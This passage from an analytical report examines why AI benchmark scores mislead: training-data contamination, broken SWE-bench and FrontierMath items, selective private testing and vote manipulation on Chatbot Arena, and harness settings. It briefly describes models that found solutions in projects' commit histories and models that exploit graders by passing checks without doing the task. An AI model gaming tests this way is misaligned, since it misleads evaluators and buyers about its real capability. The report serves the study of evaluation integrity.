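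The consortium's other replies are weaker. Ellamind tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the overall results. This is useful evidence, but Ellamind is a member of the consortium and helped to build the model. The consortium also stressed that the affected data made up a tiny fraction of the total. All of QA-base was only about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase, and the GPQA questions were a small part of QA-base. But even many copies of a test set would be a tiny fraction of the training data. If each of the 448 GPQA questions takes up 300 tokens, a thousand copies of the whole set would come to about 134 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the 27 trillion the consortium trained Soofi S on.

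### Whether large training runs wash contamination out

A better argument that contamination matters little is that models forget. Training adjusts the same parameters repeatedly over trillions of tokens, so the effect of a few test questions may fade as the model trains on later text. If so, contamination would matter less as training runs grow.

Results from Soofi S offer some support for this. It was trained on reworded GPQA-Diamond questions and still got more than half of them wrong, while the small Llama models that Yang and colleagues trained on reworded MMLU questions got at least 80% right. GPQA questions are harder, but dilution probably explains part of the difference, because Soofi S was also trained on more than 6 trillion tokens of other material.

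The good results of leading models on GSM1k are weaker evidence than they seem that these models have not memorised test questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or that the models may reason well enough to solve new problems. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, the leading models may still have memorised test questions. A model that solves 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from contamination, even if it has memorised the entire test.

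Forgetting also depends on when the model saw the questions. Trillions of later tokens can overwrite an item seen early in training, but developers tend to add practice questions near the end. The consortium used QA-base in the second of its three phases, after the first 20 trillion tokens. It put its best data there because it believed a model retains material best while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, is falling. If that is right, a model also retains leaked test questions best when it sees them during that period.

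The cleanest way to measure the effect would be to repeat that phase with the corrected QA-base and compare the two models. The full run took about 253,000 GPU-hours, so repeating a quarter of it would take more than 60,000 if GPU-hours are proportional to the number of tokens. A far cheaper test would be to write a few hundred new science questions in the style of GPQA, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic, and see whether Soofi S keeps its lead over Nemotron on them.

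## Broken test items and the SWE-bench audits

A test item can be faulty even if no model has ever seen it. Suppose a mathematics benchmark lists 36 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer is 63. A model that solves the problem gets no credit. A model gets the point only if it makes the same mistake as the benchmark's builders or has memorised their answer. If a contract requires a score on this benchmark, the mistake becomes part of the requirement, because the score depends on what the grader accepts.

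Such errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of items are faulty and no model passes them, they account for a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. At that level, a developer who needs a few more points has few valid items left to gain them from.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench tasks work like the earlier date library example. Each task comes from the public history of one of 12 open-source Python projects, whose maintainers have already accepted a human fix for it. The model does not see the tests.

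OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests used for scoring. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the human repair. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after it, and check that the model has not broken anything else. The model earns the point only if its repair passes every test in both groups.

Whoever wrote the human repair usually also wrote the FAIL_TO_PASS tests to check it, so the tests may reject other repairs that work equally well. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checks the exact wording of a warning, including its version numbers. They agreed on that wording in a discussion the model cannot see. A model that made the setting work would fail the test.

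To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers rated how vague each task's report was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the hardest as it could, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

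OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model could work autonomously enough to pose a risk. An unfair test is dangerous for that purpose because it makes a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it is.

The 500 tasks cover a narrow range of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that nearly half came from the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour each. A buyer who requires a score of 70% on this set is mostly requiring the ability to make small repairs to well-known Python software.

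### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

In the six months to February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

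In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct repair did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A repair that works but gives the function another name crashes the test file and fails.

Another 26 tasks had tests that OpenAI calls too wide because they checked behaviour missing from the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function that finds modular roots, but the original repair fixed three faults, and the tests cover all of them. Models often fixed the fault in the description and failed on the other two. A developer could raise its model's score on such tasks by training it to change more than the user asked for, which many customers would not want. The remaining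 seven tasks had other problems.

The audit also found signs that models had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the human repair or exact wording for some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and manually reviewed the strongest cases. This is good evidence that all three models had memorised some tasks, but it does not measure how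 much this raised their scores.

### How reliable the 59.4% is

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified and competes on it, so it is not a neutral judge of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rival models' scores. However, OpenAI was also admitting faults in its own benchmark and memorisation by its own model.

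Brand and Denain produced a lower estimate, that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, compared with 16.4% for the 82 tasks OpenAI identified. They based it on 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems of mid-2025 had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid using a strict standard. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their report, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still gives the 5 to 10% figure. OpenAI reviewed more tasks with more reviewers, which is a reason to prefer its figure, but the two audits also seem to have used different definitions of a flaw.

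A third check suggests the opposite of OpenAI's. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects reviewed failed repairs on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a repair they would have accepted. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, and the maintainers may have rejected some working repairs over style. Even so, they would probably have found more than one case if unfair tests explained most failures.

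### A ceiling near 84%

If OpenAI's count is right, 418 of the 500 tasks are free of the flaws it found, and a model that solves only those scores 83.6%. A model would have to pass at least seven flawed tasks to meet a threshold of 85%, and at least 32 to meet one of 90%.

The best score in February 2026, 80.9%, was below this ceiling. A model that reached it by solving only sound tasks would have had to solve 97% of them. If it had also passed 31 flawed tasks, the number GPT-5.2 solved among those OpenAI thought almost impossible, it would have needed to solve only 89% of the sound ones. The same score can therefore reflect rather different levels of skill.

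A score above 84% does not prove that a model memorised anything. A model may happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, which is natural for a function that gets annotations. A careful programmer working on the SymPy function might notice the other two faults and fix them too. Someone who knows Django well could know about `edit_only` from its release notes, much as GPT-5.2 did. That knowledge helps with work on Django but not with a company's private code.

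### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

In the February announcement, OpenAI advised other developers to report results on SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, made by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. According to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public and the rest held back. On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

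In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its advice. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and studied the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731) and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some.

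The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Weak tests do not lower the highest score a model can reach without cheating, so any estimate of that score for SWE-bench Pro has to exclude them.

| | Agents and researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly because the tests were too weak | 30 | 69 |
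| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score without passing the 170 or 180 | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The best score, 80.3%, corresponds to 587 tasks, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least 26 tasks with unfair tests or descriptions by the first count and at least 36 by the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was also above both ceilings, at 77.8% in April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Some of these passes could have come from good guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also found the solutions in the projects' commit histories, which led the ranking firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark before OpenAI did.

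OpenAI again did this audit itself, but the findings have some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, includes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The comparable shares in OpenAI's two reviews, leaving out weak tests, are 23% and 25%.

### Repairs that pass but are not good enough

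OpenAI's February audit could reveal little about weak tests because it looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble passing. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 repairs by five AI models on 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. METR's main result, by contrast, covers only repairs that had passed the automatic tests.

To account for how strict maintainers can be, METR also had them review human repairs that their projects had accepted years ago, and they approved only 68%. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the automatic tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Many rejections were for poor style, but in other cases the repair broke unrelated code or did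 not fix the problem.

METR warns against treating this result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. But the result still means that a buyer who reads 70% on SWE-bench Verified as 70% of repairs ready to use is overestimating how many are usable.

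A buyer cannot assume that the errors from narrow tests and weak tests cancel out. Two models may both score 70% even though one writes sound repairs in its own way and loses points to narrow tests, while the other writes sloppy repairs and gains points from weak tests.

### The footnotes on memorised tasks

The footnotes on memorisation that Ganhotra quotes concern SWE-bench scores from April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not say in its note whether GPT-5.5 itself showed signs of memorisation.

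Anthropic reports in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7* that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version held after it removed every problem that showed signs of memorisation. On SWE-bench Pro that lead was about 11 points. This is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade from Opus 4.6. The blogger ddxgz complains in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic neither identified the removed problems nor gave the score without them.

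### The corrections to FrontierMath

A private benchmark written by experts can also contain wrong answers. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept almost entirely private. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the grader rejects a correct solution.

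In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these errors were real. If they all were, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Epoch released a second version of the benchmark on 12 June, after human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

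Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's announcement that, after the corrections, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted the scores much more than the comparisons between models. Keeping the problems private protected them from contamination but let few outsiders check them. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

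### A contract that names a withdrawn benchmark

Suppose a company signed a contract in January 2026 that required a coding model to score at least 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Despite OpenAI's announcement a month later, the 500 tasks are still online and a model that scores 70% still complies. The requirement may still exclude very weak models, but the buyer can no longer treat a pass as solid evidence that the model will fix new bugs.

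The buyer might have followed OpenAI's advice and asked the vendor to switch to SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made that change to its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI withdrew the advice five months after giving it, so the buyer would have had to renegotiate again. The buyer would also have needed a new pass mark, because a 70% requirement on SWE-bench Pro would have excluded GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model when it came out in April.

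A buyer could also keep the benchmark and leave out the broken tasks. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, although in 2024 it released the ratings for every task it screened. The buyer would have to repeat the audit, which in February took at least 828 separate reviews.

The parties may also disagree about which tasks the contract covers. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the others do not work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that solves 334 tasks scores 70.0% out of 477, but 66.8% out of 500 if it fails all 23 omitted tasks. The effect is usually much smaller. In Epoch's example, leaving out the 16 tasks it does not run changes GPT-5 mini's score by 0.1 points, which could still matter to a vendor right at the pass mark.

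Corrections to a benchmark cause larger disputes. If a contract from early 2026 requires 50% on FrontierMath without naming a version, a model might fail on the original problems and pass on the corrected ones. The vendor would argue for the corrected set, with good reason, since the original marked right answers wrong. But the buyer may have chosen 50% based on scores on the original set, where that score was harder to reach.

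## Private testing and selective publication on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site has no answer key and no fixed list of questions for a model to memorise. Researchers from several universities launched it in 2023. The organisation that runs it later called itself LMArena and now calls itself Arena. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment based on the site's scores.

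Developers could still influence their scores by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing the result of only one. In one well-known case, the version that ranked near the top was not the one released to the public. Outside researchers and the site's organisers disagree about how much private testing distorts the ranking. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates chance variation in the votes from real differences between versions.

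### How votes become an Arena score

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that analysts also use to rank sports teams. It gives each AI model *i* a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(voter prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a more readable scale:

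Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

On this scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the non-tied votes between them.

| Lead | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every β leaves them unchanged. A buyer who required a score of 1,300 would therefore also have to name a reference model or a date.

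The method can compare models that have never faced each other in a battle. If model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, and should beat C in 76% of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) lists the assumptions behind such inferences. The kind of prompt must stay the same over time, a chain of battles must connect all the models, and sampling must be unbiased so that each model's record represents its performance. A developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best record violates this last assumption.

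The number of votes limits how precise a score can be. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of β after *n* votes is 2/√*n*, or 347.4/√*n* points on the Arena's scale. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and a version of it ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they tried seemed no better than several that ranked below it. The second-place version was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta described as "optimized for conversationality" and had not released. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

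In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to revise its rules.

Chance variation in the votes can hardly explain a gap of thirty places. The first ranking may well have been accurate for the experimental model, whose replies voters liked, but it was a mistake to treat it as a ranking of the model that people could download.

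### The audit of private testing

At the end of that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of the site that draws on 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. LMArena's published data omit battles with unreleased models, so the researchers wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles through daily visits to the site from January to March 2025. The script sent the anonymous models a prompt about their identity, and many returned responses such as "Llama, trained by Meta."

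In this way the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Models' answers about their own origin are not always reliable, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. But the researchers had dozens of answers for many of Meta's variants, so its total is unlikely to be far off.

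In their audit, Singh and colleagues had no access to Meta's private scores, so they could not tell whether Meta chose its top-scoring version or how far ahead of the others that version was.

Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work for Cohere, which develops the Command and Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating the site after one of their models appeared in surprisingly few battles. LMArena also has an interest in the outcome, since its business depends on people trusting the ranking.

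Singh and colleagues accuse LMArena of an unstated policy that let a few favoured companies test many variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies this. LMArena had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. It maintains that any developer may enter as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies enter more because they build more models. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

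The rules were public but may not have been clear. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. A small laboratory could have read the earlier rules as allowing it to test only one model at a time. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, though such laboratories may also have had fewer versions to test.

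### Who receives the votes

When a model takes part in a battle, its developer can see the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the resulting data and OpenAI 20.4%. The Arena had collected about 3 million votes by then, and each battle sends the prompt to two models, so a fifth of the data is about 1.2 million prompts.

LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when its own statistics gave 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the smaller one covers only models under fully open-source licences. In the revised paper, 41 such models received 8.9% of the data. Another 83 models, whose developers publish the parameters under more restrictive terms, received 29.7%. The combined share is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The remaining 119 models are proprietary and received 61.4%, so an average proprietary model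 received about 1.7 times as much data as an average open one.

Part of the imbalance comes from how often the site shows each model. Singh and colleagues report that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with about 3% for models from the Allen Institute for AI. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way. The 34% figure is probably too high, because it is the highest daily rate among all of a company's models in samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, but sampling luck cannot explain a tenfold difference.

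The site also retires models. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had taken part in ten or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects only the prompts users sent before it was retired. Between April 2023 and January 2025 the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would now have too low a score. In a small simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others as well. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

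### Identical copies with different scores

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that reads images, to measure what a developer might gain by entering twice. They did not tell LMArena that the copies were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is no more than the expected noise. It is right about this. The intervals extend about 21 points in each direction. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 15. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 17 or more points about a quarter of the time.

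But this noise also makes a second entry worthwhile. A developer who can discard the lower of two such scores gains 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 6 points. Passing the four models in between would usually raise the developer's model by fewer than four places, because the Arena takes the intervals into account when it ranks models.

The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their intervals overlap slightly too, but that does not prove the versions are equally good. The difference has a standard error of about 17 points, and luck alone would produce a gap of 38 or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

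### How much the best of many versions gains

The most heated part of the dispute concerned a simulation of how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues gave different results in different sections and versions of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with LMArena's criticisms, describes the original plot as showing a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. The main text of the revised paper gives about 50 points from 20 variants, but its summary of findings still gives about 100 points, from ten variants. The abstract of the conference version gives no figure.

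| Estimate | Variants | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original plot, according to *Feedback on Figure 7* | 20 | 100 points |
| Singh and colleagues, revised summary | 10 | about 100 points |
| Singh and colleagues, revised main text | 20 | about 50 points |
| Singh and colleagues, identical variants with 3,000 votes each | 50 | at most about 18 points |
| LMArena, simulation with 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 points |

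The last two rows have nearly the same values because both describe identical variants whose scores differ only by chance. The formula for the best of several equal candidates gives a similar answer. With 50 variants, the expected maximum is 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the inflation depends on the number of votes as follows.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
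|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 20.5 points | 24.7 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 11.8 points | 14.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 6.5 points | 7.8 points |

Variants on the Arena are judged on different prompts by different voters, unlike variants tested on a fixed set of items, so their scores share little random error that would reduce these figures. Even so, a score that is 14 points too high implies a win rate of only about 52% against an equally strong opponent with a correct score. LMArena is right that noise alone cannot produce a gain of 100 points.

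The larger gains require real differences between the variants. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example that Singh and colleagues use. With 3,000 votes each, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points, and the best of 50 will be about 47 points above the average. The correction for luck from the first section shows how much of this to believe:

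47 × 20² / (20² + 6.3²) ≈ 43 points.

Only about 4 of the 47 points are due to luck. The rest reflect a version that Arena voters prefer, and will also appear in votes collected after the release.

The technical note objects that the simulation's result depends on the spread between variants, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. That is a fair criticism of the simulation. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, the true scores need a standard deviation of about 26 points. To gain 100 points from ten variants, they need about 65. The only direct evidence comes from two versions of Aya Vision 32B, whose 38-point gap suggests a standard deviation of roughly 24 points after allowing for noise. One pair is far too little to settle the question, but it makes a 50-point gain seem plausible and a 100-point gain doubtful.

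LMArena does not consider the real part of the gain a distortion, arguing in the note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". According to The Decoder, LMArena also called it positive if private testing helps developers optimise models for millions of people's preferences. If a developer releases the winning version, users get a model that voters like better, and the model's score is nearly correct.

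The ranking can still mislead people about the developers. Suppose one company's versions average 1200 points with a standard deviation of 20, and it tests 50 of them. Another company's versions average 1230, but it enters only one, which it chose without using Arena votes. The first company can expect to release a model with a true score of about 1243 and come out ahead, although its versions are worse on average. It would be right to use the ranking to choose between the two released models for ordinary conversation, but not to judge which company is better at building models.

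A gain with Arena voters also may not help anyone else. If the winning version stood out for its friendly tone, those 43 points might not help a company that wants a model to check invoices. The extra votes after release would confirm only that voters prefer that version.

### Training on Arena data

Private testing also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts in one period with a single variant, and 19.4% with three. To test how useful such data are, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles.

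An AI judge, GPT-4o, then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the Arena's organisers selected from users' submissions. The researchers also tested the copies on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

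The paper's abstract describes this as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not support any claim about Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's results and the Arena's ranking.

That correlation is weaker support than it appears, because it describes models that various developers had already built. It could fail for models trained specifically on Arena data, which is Goodhart's original point. Such training might improve a model's ratings from GPT-4o more than its ratings from people, so LMArena is right that nobody should expect the win rate among human voters to double. But training on real Arena prompts would probably have some effect on human votes, and LMArena's own policy offers developers the conversations to help them improve their models.

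Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU results as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena, but the evidence does not fully support this. A model might get better at explaining things or following instructions without scoring higher on multiple-choice questions, and they did not test the copies on other kinds of open-ended tasks. They also present no evidence that any particular company trained on its Arena data, though they think it likely.

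### The Arena's rules since 2025

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the model received 2,000 fresh votes after its release. LMArena (2025) replaced this with a broader but vaguer rule in its policy of 8 September. Any model that a developer tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it receives "enough" fresh votes, and the policy does not give a number.

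Such a rule helps more if the Arena discards the old votes. If it keeps them, a model chosen for a lucky score on 3,000 votes will still have three fifths of the inflation after another 2,000. For the best of 50 identical variants, that is about 9 of the original 14 points. If the Arena counts only the new votes, the inflation from luck disappears at once. Neither method removes the gain from choosing the version that voters like best.

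The September policy also confirmed that every developer may test multiple variants if the site has capacity. LMArena shares a variant's results privately with the developer once it has enough votes (at least 1,000). The developer may withdraw the variant before then. The site now keeps a public list of retired models.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, contains rules that closely fit the Maverick case. A developer may have a model listed shortly before its general release, but must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

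The latest version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions. It omits a sentence from the two earlier versions that let developers choose a system prompt for testing a public model. If developers can no longer do this, the change is useful, because a few lines of instructions about tone could make the tested model more appealing than the one customers use.

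If Arena had enforced these rules in April 2025, the experimental Maverick could not have stayed in second place. LMArena claims it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's ranking. A written confirmation at least makes a developer responsible for any mismatch.

Arena has not adopted the audit's main proposals. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Under the latest policy, a company can still test 27 variants and publish only one result. Developers cannot stop the test of a model that is already public, so they can publish selectively only before release.

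### Votes from people who want a model to win

These calculations assume that people vote honestly. Singh and colleagues did not study dishonest voting, but they cite several groups that did. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that attackers with few resources could identify which model wrote an anonymous reply and then vote for the model they favoured. Zhao and colleagues (2024) and Min and colleagues (2025) also reported that strategic votes could raise a model's rank.

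The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how many votes an attacker would need. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 votes against opponents as strong as itself. If an attacker adds 89 wins, the ratio of wins to losses rises from 1 to about 1.06, and the score rises by

400 × log₁₀(1,589 / 1,500) ≈ 10 points.

If the model appears in one battle in ten, the attacker would need about 900 battles to find 89 that include it. This would be tedious by hand, but a program could do it easily unless the site detected it. The same attack on a model with 30,000 votes would take ten times as many battles.

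The Arena limits votes from each internet address, uses a service to detect bots, and looks for suspicious voting patterns. It also discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, but an attacker may still recognize a model by its style. Singh and colleagues note that developers have a particular advantage in identifying their own models, because LMArena tells them when a test begins and which alias their model has. They do not claim that any developer has used this information to cheat.

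### Why new prompts did not remove the pressure

New prompts are a good but imperfect defence against memorised answers, because Arena users often ask the same things. In a sample of 197,217 single-turn conversations from Cohere's models, about 20% of prompts in an average month were duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Memorising a good answer to every December prompt would therefore have given a model only limited help in January.

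The kinds of questions people ask and voters' tastes change more slowly than the individual prompts. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also cuts off prompts at 12,000 characters, which excludes most long documents. Without seeing any prompts in advance, a developer who knows this can concentrate on short questions about programming and popular culture, and learn from earlier votes what length and tone of reply people prefer.

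The Arena is closer to a distribution requirement than to a fixed-set requirement, but its distribution is the prompts its visitors type, and those visitors also grade the answers. A law firm that wants accurate summaries of 80-page contracts has a different target distribution and needs a stricter grader. If developers tune their models for Arena visitors, the scores may rise without the summaries getting better.

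Selective publication works as well with new prompts as with old ones, because it depends on who decides which results to release. The experimental Maverick would probably have ranked high again even with entirely new prompts and voters. The discrepancy became visible only when LMArena tested the version that Meta had released.

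## Test setups and models that exploit the grader

Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the model's prompt, tools, effort setting and number of attempts, and these choices can change the score more than switching to a rival model would. The model can also raise its score in ways the evaluator did not intend, by finding the answers during the test or by producing work that passes the grading program without doing the task.

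### How settings change the score of an unchanged model

Even for a multiple-choice test, evaluators have to choose the prompt and settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Each words the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1, where temperature controls how random the model's answers are. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% on a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch saw about as much variation when it kept the settings the same.

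Tools make a bigger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the agent software in the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15.

The score can also depend on which company runs the model. Many evaluators use open-weight models through commercial services, and Epoch AI found that some of these services returned errors or cut answers short. One ignored the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, differed by 23 points between its own interface and a standard one. Faults like these usually lower scores, so a buyer could reject a model that would have passed if run properly.

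Extra attempts help most on questions that a model sometimes gets right. If its chance of success on a question is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

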